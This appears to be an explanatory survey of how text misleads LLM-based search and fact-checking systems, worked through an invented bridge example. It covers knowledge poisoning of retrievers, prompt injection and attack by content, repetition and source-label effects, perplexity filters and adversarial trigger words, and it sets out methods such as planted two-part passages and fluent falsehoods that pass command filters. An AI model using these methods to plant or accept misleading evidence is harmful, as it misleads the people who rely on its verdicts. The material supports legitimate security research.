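# Text written to mislead language models that search and check facts

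## How language models read for people, and how text can mislead them

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a text with plausible words. Search engines, chatbots and fact-checking tools use them to read for people. Someone asks a question, software fetches a few web pages, and a model writes a single answer from them. A *model reader* is a model that reads documents this way and reports an answer or a judgement to someone else. Its conclusion is its *verdict*, which may be a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", or a stance on a disputed issue. Text that misleads a model reader can change what people are told even if they never open the page that contains it.

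A person reading search results can see that one comes from a newspaper and another from an obscure site. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that users of search agents no longer check the raw results and rely on the agent's summary instead. The summarized pages still come from the open web, where anyone can publish.

### One claim through a fact-checking system

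Fact-checking is a convenient case to study because the verdict is a label that researchers can mark right or wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), describes the usual system as four tasks in sequence: picking out a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification.

Suppose someone in the invented town of Tarnwick posts that the council closed the Orle Bridge to lorries because inspectors had found cracks in it. In fact the council closed the bridge to repaint it, and the inspectors found no cracks. The correct verdict is "refuted". The claim passes the first task easily, since it is specific enough to check and a false rumour about a cracked bridge could do harm. ("The Orle Bridge is ugly" would not pass.)

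What happens next depends on the system. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes one that uses live web searches. A model first turns the claim into search queries, which in the bridge case might cover the closure and the inspection separately. A search engine returns pages, and the model summarises each page individually and discards those that do not help. It then combines the summaries into one analysis, noting where they agree and conflict, and may search again if something is missing. For example, the first round might confirm the closure but give no reason for it, so a second query would search for the inspection report. Finally, the model assigns the verdict and writes an explanation, in this case that the closure happened but the council's notice gives repainting as the reason.

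*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a simpler design, which won a fact-checking competition that year. Software splits a stored collection of web pages into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, finds the 40 chunks closest in meaning to the claim, and keeps ten of them. A single call to a model (Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters) then produces questions and answers, each tied to a source, and a score from 1 to 5 for every possible verdict. The system chooses the verdict with the highest score. For the bridge, one question might be why the council closed it, and the answer would point to the chunk containing the notice.

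Both designs are forms of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a model then writes from them. The component that selects the documents is called the *retriever*.

Written justifications are becoming a larger part of what fact-checking systems produce. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the plan for a yearly set of fact-checking competitions, adds a task in which systems write the whole fact-checking article. A fuller explanation gives careful readers more to check, but it also gives everyone else more reasons to believe the verdict when it is wrong.

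On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims already judged by professional fact-checkers, ClaimCheck reached the right verdict 76.4% of the time using the small model Qwen3-4B. Putta and colleagues report that, without any evidence, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0% and GPT-4o scored 53.2%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten both, since 61.0% of the test claims carry that label. Much of ClaimCheck's accuracy therefore comes from the text it retrieves, which gives an attacker good reason to target that text. Ordinary benchmark scores don't measure how well a system resists such an attack because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the standard benchmarks, including AVeriTeC, all assume clean and complete evidence.

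### How a retriever ranks passages

To find text that is close in meaning, many retrievers use *embeddings*. A neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever converts the claim or query in the same way and looks for the passages whose vectors lie nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

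cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results) and |a| is the length of the vector. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the ranking. In this example, the claim about the Orle Bridge has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5.

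| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with the claim | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report on the bridge closure | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| History of Tarnwick's cattle market | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |

The news report ranks first because its vector points in nearly the same direction as the claim's, and the cosine ignores vector length. Some retrievers rank by the dot product alone, which depends on length as well as direction. They would rank the cattle market first, with a score of 30 to the news report's 24, because its vector is longer. The two measures give the same order when every vector has the same length.

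A retriever then passes on the *k* best passages, often five or ten. The calculation ignores whether a passage is true. A passage that only repeated the claim word for word would have the vector (3, 4) and a cosine similarity of exactly 1, ahead of the honest news report. Some systems also try to limit repetition. Ullrich and Drchal's retriever, for example, chooses its ten chunks partly for how much they differ from one another, which should make it harder for copies of one passage to fill all ten places.

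### Where text can interfere

Someone who wants the system to give the wrong answer about the bridge can manipulate the claim, the evidence or the model's training data. Rewording the claim may make the system find different pages or interpret the same pages differently. Liu and colleagues count 38 published methods of attacking claims and 13 of attacking evidence, so research on attacking claims is older and larger than the current interest in web search might suggest.

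Interfering with the evidence means changing what the retriever finds. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways to do this: writing misleading evidence, inserting documents into the collection a system draws on, and manipulating the ranking so that a bad document appears earlier. In practice an attacker usually needs some of each. A *planted passage* is text that somebody places in a source so that a retriever will find it and a model that reads it will be misled. *Knowledge poisoning* is the use of planted passages against a RAG system. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-copied study of the method, suggests that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, post fake news, host a website or, for a company's private collection, use an insider.

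Poisoning the training data changes the model, which Zou and colleagues consider difficult when the model comes from a large company. A planted passage leaves the model unchanged and takes effect as soon as a retriever returns it. The claim and the retrieved evidence are the main concern here. Training data matters mainly for LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that models absorb or cite it.

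### Prompt injection and attack by content

Most security work on model readers has dealt with *prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a third party misleading a model by slipping malicious instructions into the material it processes. A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved pages as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction. For example, a page about the Orle Bridge might contain a command, in white text on a white background, to report that the bridge has cracks.

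In the position paper *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that an attacker does not need to give the model a command. The attacker can instead supply false, slanted or incomplete information and let the model draw the conclusion, which Schlichtkrull calls an *attack by content*. Two invented advertisements for airline tickets illustrate the difference. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an instruction. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This second advertisement contains only information, and whether it is an attack depends on whether the seller will really pay, which cannot be determined from the wording.

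The paper presents such attacks, delivered through retrieved documents, as previously unstudied. Its name for them is newer than the attacks themselves, since Zou and colleagues had planted false passages the year before, without relying on commands. The paper's contribution is to group research on fact-checking with research on the security of AI agents (models that search and take actions for a user).

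In a small experiment, Schlichtkrull also had Claude Opus 4 draft 60 fictional scenarios, ten each in finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products, and edited them for plausibility. In each, a model received a user's task and one misleading text that it had supposedly found during research, and had to decide, yes or no, whether to forward the text to the user. The 19 models forwarded 88.6% of the texts on average, ranging from 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 98.3% (Command R+, Command A and Gemma 3 4B). They forwarded texts about fake charities almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4 forwarded none of the ten healthcare texts but nine of the ten legal ones.

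These figures show that the models seldom rejected a plausible falsehood when they had no other pages to compare and could not search, but not how often they judged it to be true. The paper reports no comparison with truthful texts, so a model that answered yes to anything relevant would score as highly vulnerable, and one that refused most things would look discerning. The prompt also affected the results. Grok 3 passed along 91.7% of the texts under the plain prompt and 65.0% under the official instructions its developer uses on the social network X. Cutting the lines urging scepticism from those instructions raised the figure only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from something else in them. Schlichtkrull proposes fact-checking as a defence for agents.

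The distinction matters because a common defence against prompt injection is a filter that looks for commands. A filter that deletes the white-on-white order from the Tarnwick page would leave a sentence in ordinary type saying that inspectors found cracks. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested this with false consumer reviews that contained fabricated safety warnings. Two widely used detectors flagged between 46% and 84% of texts carrying commands, but at most 22% of the false reviews. Without a filter, the reviews steered four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash) almost as often as the commands did, on 60.4% of queries compared with 66.0%.

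Other experiments suggest that commands have become the weaker method even without a filter. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 on manipulated search results that promoted a product or service. On average, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases and a false consensus among several pages in 24.8%. The comparison favors the consensus, which occupied three search results while the hidden text occupied one. In a closer comparison on Gemini 3 Flash, the same hidden parts of a page carried either an instruction, which worked in 2.3% of cases, or a false statement of fact, which worked in 18.2%. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) kept the set of retrieved pages fixed and edited one of them. Plain claims about rankings generally moved the recommendations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 more than instructions did, though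 by different margins.

The boundary is less clear in real incidents. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, with commands wrapped in a believable story, and acknowledges that detecting them with a filter becomes as hard as detecting a lie. Even a perfect lie detector would not prevent every error, because accurate evidence can also mislead. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes search agents that go wrong on accurate evidence about a related but different question. For example, a true report of cracks in Tarnwick's railway viaduct could mislead a model checking the claim about the Orle Bridge if the model failed to notice that the report concerned a different structure.

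### How researchers score an attack

The *target verdict* is the conclusion an attacker wants the system to reach. The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of targeted claims or questions for which the system gives that verdict.

Two studies can count the same outcome differently. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked fact-checking systems with planted passages and counted a verdict of "not enough information" as a failed attack. If a planted passage moves the bridge claim from "refuted" to "not enough information", the attack has failed by this measure, but the person asking has still lost the correct answer. Chen and colleagues tried to capture such partial effects by scoring how far each answer moved towards the attacker's position. For their most elaborate attack, a chain of pages citing one another, 15.0% of the attempts counted as failures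 had still shifted the answer substantially.

An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often the system gives the target verdict without the attack. Wu and colleagues chose only claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence. They tested other models on the same claims without repeating this check, so some of the successes against those models may be mistakes they would have made anyway.

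The attacker's access matters as much as the score. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the internals of the target system, but the term covers quite different situations. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the claim, can search the web and can add passages to the collection, but cannot try anything out on the real system. Their attacker practices on a *proxy verifier*, a fact-checking model run privately as a substitute. Caville and colleagues let the attacker see the target model's answer after each edit and try again, up to 20 times, so their attacker learns far more.

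### What a planted passage has to do

A planted passage has to reach the model, change its verdict and escape notice. Achieving one of these does not ensure the others, and they can conflict. In the simplest case, described by Zou and colleagues, a passage that only copies the user's question will rank very high but mislead nobody, because it contains no answer. They solved this by writing the passage in two parts, one to match the question and the other to supply the false answer.

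Changing the verdict is harder when the search also returns honest evidence. In the Tarnwick example, the search would probably return the council's notice, and a planted passage would have to outweigh it or explain it away. Wu and colleagues treat this as a separate difficulty, and add that the written justification must also fit the false verdict.

An attack's overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step, so it can be much lower than any one of them. If 80% of planted passages get past a filter, a retriever returns 60% of those, and half of the returned passages change the verdict, the attack succeeds 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). Experiments that give the passage directly to the model measure only the last rate. Zendel and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both ways. The model chose the attacker's option on 98% of queries when it received the manipulated page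 directly, and on between 1% and 57% when a retriever had to find such a page among others, depending on the retriever and how many pages it returned.

Notice can come from software or from people. One automatic check uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

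perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

which is the same as the Nth root of 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N). Take three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4: the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Replace the last token with a meaningless string whose probability is 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 40. A filter set to reject anything above 20 would catch the second text and pass the first.

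A perplexity filter works against the garbled text that some automated attacks produce. It does little against fluent falsehoods, because "the inspectors found cracks" is about as predictable as "the inspectors found no cracks". Zou and colleagues tested perplexity filtering against their planted passages and found it insufficient.

A person reviewing the sources would look first at the *surface topic*, what a passage appears to be about, and might accept a page on gardening without checking it but examine one on bridges. The final answer can also raise suspicion. Chen and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate the credibility of answers from 0 to 1 without telling it which came from successful attacks. Answers that had adopted the attacker's recommendation averaged 0.39, and the others averaged 0.79. On a subset about consumer technology, the models that had written the corrupted answers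 rated them 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30.

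## What persuades a model compared with what persuades a person

A model can read a planted passage without changing its verdict. Whether it does depends partly on how the passage is written, and the features that persuade a person may not persuade a model. Researchers usually study this by giving a model two texts that disagree, changing one feature of one text, and counting how often the model's answer changes.

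### Relevance to the question

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a collection that pairs disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that argue for each answer. GPT-4 wrote the questions. The researchers turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and took the top 20 results for each. From every page they extracted the 512-token passage closest in meaning to the question. Two models labelled the side each text took, and the researchers dropped any text on which the labels differed.

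In each trial, a model read one passage arguing "yes" and one arguing "no" and had to answer from those two texts alone. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. Suppose the question is whether the Orle Bridge is safe for lorries. A passage arguing "yes" is paired with five passages arguing "no", once in each order, which makes ten trials. If the model answers "yes" in seven, the passage has a win rate of 70%. The researchers used both orders because the order of the texts can affect the answer.

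The researchers tested five models from 2023: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. A passage's win rate was unrelated to its reading ease or variety of vocabulary. For every model except GPT-4, it was strongly related to how close the passage was in meaning to the question. The researchers then had Claude Instant edit the passages, and compared the results with a control edit that added a line thanking the reader. Adding scientific references or extra information, or rewriting the text to sound more objective or technical, made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised it, even when they added just one sentence saying what the text was about.

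Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that matter to people. For evidence about people, they relied on earlier research on how users judge websites and did not ask anyone to judge the same passages. They also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could not consider the publisher's reputation. One of the successful edits added a sentence that made the passage's position obvious, which may have helped simply by making the text clearer.

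The models were also poor judges of what would persuade them. When asked to rate how convincing a single passage was on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave ratings that bore little relation to the win rates. Anyone trying to attack or defend a model therefore has to observe its answers to find out what changes them.

### Source labels and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the source labels that ConflictingQA left out. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two small tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice without labels, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. If a value's probability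 rises from 50% to 60% when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Signs of credibility therefore affect models, at least when they appear as a label on the text.

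Repetition overturned this ranking. When the models saw one table from a government agency and two identical tables from the same social media user, all 13 favoured the repeated value. The average shift was 30 percentage points, nearly as large as the 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's value. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered much more than the number of sources.

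People have a similar weakness, the *illusory truth effect*, in which hearing a statement once makes it seem more accurate the next time. For an attacker, posting the same false statement twice is far easier than gaining control of a government website. Schuster and colleagues told the models to weigh the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Their experiment used tables instead of prose and gave the models no room to reason before choosing, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an ordinary search answer.

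Other experiments confirm that labels matter. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four models earlier answers to reading, reasoning and moral questions. The models conformed more to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from friends or other language models, even when the experts were wrong. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence that always contained the right answer but varied in quality. The models stated more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source, was more detailed or included more recent findings, but their answers were not always more accurate.

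Following a label can still be reasonable. If a reader knows only that one of two conflicting figures is official, that figure is the better choice. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), another study of such cues, warns against treating a model's sensitivity to them as a measure of factual correctness.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, started with 15 page features that earlier research had linked to visibility in AI answers. Five of them significantly raised the chance that a model would retrieve and cite a page: accurate technical terms, a summary near the top, references in the text, statistics and safety advice. An authoritative tone was not among the five. References may therefore help a page get found and cited even if, as in the ConflictingQA experiment, they don't make a model more likely to accept its conclusion.

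### Arguments that changed someone's mind

The studies so far infer the difference between models and people from separate experiments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared the two on the same texts. They used replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind marks the reply that persuaded them with a delta symbol (Δ). The researchers took replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and matched each with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

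Eight models read the replies one at a time: DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played the part of the original poster and said whether the reply had changed "its" view. The researchers compared the answers with what the real posters had done, using *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses:

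κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Exactly half of the replies in this collection were successful, so a model that guessed at random would agree with the posters half the time, however often it said yes. This makes pₑ 0.5. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most often, on 58.9% of replies, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, which corresponds to about 54% agreement.

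The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones. Still, the models agreed with one another more than with people. Kappas for pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548.

Low agreement with the posters does not prove that models judge arguments differently from people. Another person might also have struggled to guess a poster's reaction, which depends on knowledge and mood that do not appear in the text, and the study does not report how well people would have done. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have changed the poster's mind later in the discussion. The features associated with success are more informative because they show how models and people differ.

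Chen, Chen and Li used logistic regression to estimate how nine features related to success, with one regression for the posters and one for the eight models together. The results are *odds ratios*, where a value above 1 means replies with more of the feature had better odds of changing the reader's view, and a value below 1 means they had worse odds.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
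| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary different from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive wording ("certainly", "nothing") | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just short of significance) | 1.05 |
| Inclusive wording ("we", "our") | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Confident wording also helped persuade people but made no measurable difference to the models. Inclusive wording, a common way of building rapport, had no reliable effect on people and made replies less persuasive to the models.

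Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new vocabulary, but models were less likely to say they had changed theirs. The study scored this novelty by comparing the words in the post and the reply, leaving out common ones such as "the". It divided the number of words the two share by the number of different words in the two together, then subtracted the result from 1. If the post uses "bridge", "closed", "cracks" and "lorries" and the reply uses "bridge", "closed", "council" and "repainting", they share two words out of six, so the novelty score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

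One explanation is that people who have already thought about their opinion need to hear something new, while a model gives more weight to text that stays close to the subject. This would fit the effect of relevance in ConflictingQA, although those passages stayed close to a question, while these replies stay close to an opinion they oppose. The effects are small. If a reply has an even chance of success, one more unit of novelty on the regression's scale raises that chance to 53.4% with people and lowers it to 47.7% with models. The novelty measure would also miss a new argument made in old words. In a second analysis with forty features, several of which measure shared vocabulary in slightly different ways, the overlap of content words had no significant effect on either group. The contrast is worth investigating, but it is too weak to predict how a particular passage will fare.

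The researchers also had GPT-5.1 label the kinds of appeal in each reply. Purely emotional appeals changed the view of 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. That gap is based on about 60 replies, because only 1% relied on emotion alone. Models were persuaded more often than posters when a reply combined other appeals with credibility signals, such as personal experience, expertise or a named authority. The roughly 900 replies that used reasoning, emotion and credibility together persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. Agreement between models and people did not clearly depend on whether the original post concerned a fact, a value or a policy.

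The main limit of the comparison is that the models were playing a role, since they had no opinion of their own to change. When Chen, Chen and Li asked them instead to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded, all eight became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of all replies to about 20%. The values for most textual cues also moved closer to those for people. A model that checks a claim against web pages is doing neither task, and changing the role alone had a large effect, so the detailed results may not carry over to fact-checking.

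### Tone, citations and majorities in recent models

Developers also use models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests how irrelevant cues affect such judges, using five models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In every pair, one answer was better according to the data set. The researchers altered one of the answers, or added a remark about it, and checked whether the judge's choice changed. They also sent the original prompts twice so they could subtract the changes that happen by chance.

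The table gives the share of correct choices for the median 2026 judge.

| Cue | Without the cue | Cue on the better answer | Cue on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful) | 97% | 30% | 99% |
| Invented citation | 67% | 31% | 89% |
| Padding with redundant sentences | 97% | 85% | 98% |

All three cues pushed the judges away from the answer that carried them. An invented citation on the worse answer therefore made the judges look more accurate, because avoiding the citation led them to the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, rewarded both citations and padding, while GPT-4o already avoided answers with invented citations. A trick that worked on a 2023 model may therefore backfire on its successors.

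Claims about majorities had little effect on the recent models. A note saying that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer changed between 1 and 6 choices in 100 beyond chance, compared with 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Repetition, by contrast, had a strong effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. A sentence that reports a majority is easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas repeated text looks like additional evidence. In the study of search agents by Chen, Ren and colleagues, several pages that agreed with one another were also far more effective than a hidden command. However, the experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet compared a claim about a majority with several texts that agree under the same conditions.

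Resistance to majority claims can also disappear when developers adapt a model. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A fact-checking verdict is this kind of output. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B. The majority note changed 26 and 27 in 100 of their choices beyond chance, compared with 6 in 100 for the original Qwen model.

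The strong reaction to emotion calls for careful interpretation, because both answers in the tests of tone and padding reached the same correct result and differed mainly in clarity. A judge that preferred the calmer version was not accepting a falsehood, and GPT-4-Turbo's emotional rewriting may have made the better answer less clear. Avoiding invented citations, some of them implausible, could also be good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations would settle this.

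These results fit the ChangeMyView comparison on emotion, which made a text little more persuasive to either set of models. The two tested different cues for length and credibility, which may explain why their results seem to disagree there. Long replies on ChangeMyView usually contain more argument, while padding adds words without content. People on the forum gained credibility by describing their experience or naming an authority, whereas the judges saw a made-up reference attached to an answer.

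### An experiment on human readers

For people, the closest equivalent to a test with a planted passage is the experiment in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024). They collected six short English-language articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. They then had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write three new articles on each topic. For each topic, they gave it one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

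In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 adults in the United States. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and said how far they agreed with the main claim of each. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Respondents also gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading anything, and these answers served as the control.

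| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 article from a prompt edited by a fluent speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The effect was similar across political and social groups. The figure for the best articles is probably too high, because the researchers picked them using the same survey responses that measured their success, which favours articles that scored well by chance.

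These percentages are not directly comparable with an attack success rate, since a quarter of the respondents agreed without reading any article. Of the 75.6% who would not have agreed, the original propaganda persuaded about 30% (23.0 / 75.6), assuming it turned nobody from agreement to disagreement. For the GPT-3 articles the figure is about 25%. The respondents could not choose what to read and saw no opposing article, as in an experiment that gives a passage directly to a model. The survey measured their opinions immediately after they read and did not test how long the change lasted.

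Only 38.7% of readers considered the original articles trustworthy, fewer than agreed with their claims. An article can apparently influence people who have doubts about it.

GPT-3 is now very old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda at least as persuasive. Their experiment is still a useful measurement of human readers, but it did not test whether the same articles would have changed a model's verdict. Some researchers who study attacks on models also ask people about the text. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), two misinformation experts rated the credibility of 200 pieces of fabricated evidence, and the developers of an attack called DiscourseFlip ran a user study.

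### How deceiving a model differs from deceiving people

Differences in how models and people respond to wording may fade as models change. Other differences come from how model readers work and would remain even if models and people found the same arguments convincing, though the evidence for these is uneven.

An attacker can practise on a model in private. Some fact-checking systems run on models that anyone can download, such as the Qwen3 models in ClaimCheck and AIC CTU@FEVER 8. The attacker can give such a model a passage, look at the verdict, change a sentence and try again, and the model will have no memory of the earlier version. Experiments by Wu and colleagues, Caville and colleagues, and others have tested this kind of trial and error. Propagandists can also test their articles on people, but each person can read a text for the first time only once. Goldstein and colleagues needed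 thousands of respondents to compare a few dozen articles.

Practising on one model helps an attacker mislead another only if the two have similar weaknesses, and the available measurements suggest that they often do. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, when an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's choice, it also changed another's in 81% of cases. When the first judge kept its choice, the second changed in only 10%. The overlap was weaker for every other cue. On average, the second judge changed its choice in about 25% of cases when the first did, and in 10% when the first did not. The ChangeMyView models also agreed with each other more than with people. Neither study optimised a text against one model and then tried it on another, so the results suggest that attacks can transfer but don't measure how well they work.

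The next difference is that a single page can influence answers for many people who use the same product. This is mostly inferred from how the systems work. If a page ranks highly for a question, everyone who asks that question may receive an answer based on it. Guerra and colleagues provide part of the evidence. They published one page for each of 56 obscure topics and asked three assistants about them in sceptical, excited and neutral tones. Neither the tone nor the choice of assistant had a large effect on whether the page's content appeared in the answer, although the study could not rule out smaller effects. It did not count how many real users would have seen such answers, and people who word their questions differently may get different pages. A company that discovers a deceptive site can also remove it from everyone's results at once.

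Disinformation for people often has to hold their attention and persuade them to pass it on. A passage written for a model only needs to rank high enough for the retriever to return it. It doesn't need to be shared, because of the way retrievers score text, though links and reputation still matter on the open web. There is some experimental evidence that it doesn't need emotion either. Emotional appeals were less effective on the ChangeMyView models than on people, and an emotional tone counted against an answer with the 2026 judges. Some propaganda websites are hard for people to read, which may mean their publishers are aiming at software, though poor design could also explain it.

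Misleading a model can still involve persuading a person. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already encouraged the user, perhaps in a parents' forum or chat group, to look up an unfamiliar term. The web page then has to convince only the assistant, but the earlier message still has to interest the user.

A person who repeats a false story may feel embarrassed when it is exposed and may distrust the source in future. A model has no reputation to protect, and unless its developer changes it or the product stores a record of the incident, it will have no memory of the deception when it next reads the same website. None of these experiments followed a model or a person after a deception had been exposed, so this is an argument rather than a finding. Memory can also make people easier to mislead. In the illusory truth effect, a false statement becomes more credible because the person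 has heard it before. A person can be affected by a statement heard days earlier, but in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a model needed to see the repeated statement within a single prompt.

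## Passages built by automated search over words

An algorithm can build a misleading text by trying words, measuring how each one changes a model's output and keeping those that help. The first searches of this kind measured only whether the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so they produced a lot of nonsense, and some of the "mistakes" they caused turned out to be correct answers.

### Trigger words against fact-checking models

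Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for words that would cause the same error in any text they were added to. One of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model labels a second sentence as implied by the first, contradicted by it or neither. This is close to fact-checking, with the evidence as the first sentence and the claim as the second. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. It also cut the accuracy of another model, which had not been used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50% on implied sentences.

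Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, applied the method to fact-checking. They trained a RoBERTa model, a standard text classifier of the time, on FEVER, a large dataset of claims that can be checked against Wikipedia. The search put a placeholder word in front of every claim, then replaced it with the word that moved the model most strongly towards a target verdict. On supported claims, the model had an F1 of 0.938, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly assigned ones. Its F1 fell to an average of 0.060 when the claims were preceded by one of the ten best words for turning "supported" into "refuted".

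Much of that fall came from correct answers being counted as mistakes. The researchers listed the three best triggers for each of the six possible changes of verdict, and eight of the 18 were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Suppose the evidence supports the claim "Lorries cross the Orle Bridge". Adding "no" makes it "No lorries cross the Orle Bridge", which the same evidence refutes. A model that changes its verdict is right, but the test counts a mistake because the claim still has its old label.

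Atanasova and colleagues fixed the search by adding a second model that rated how similar in meaning the claim was before and after the change. The search then had to find words that changed the verdict while keeping this rating high. With this change, only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation, but the triggers were much weaker. On supported claims, the average score with a trigger aimed at "refuted" rose from 0.060 to 0.702.

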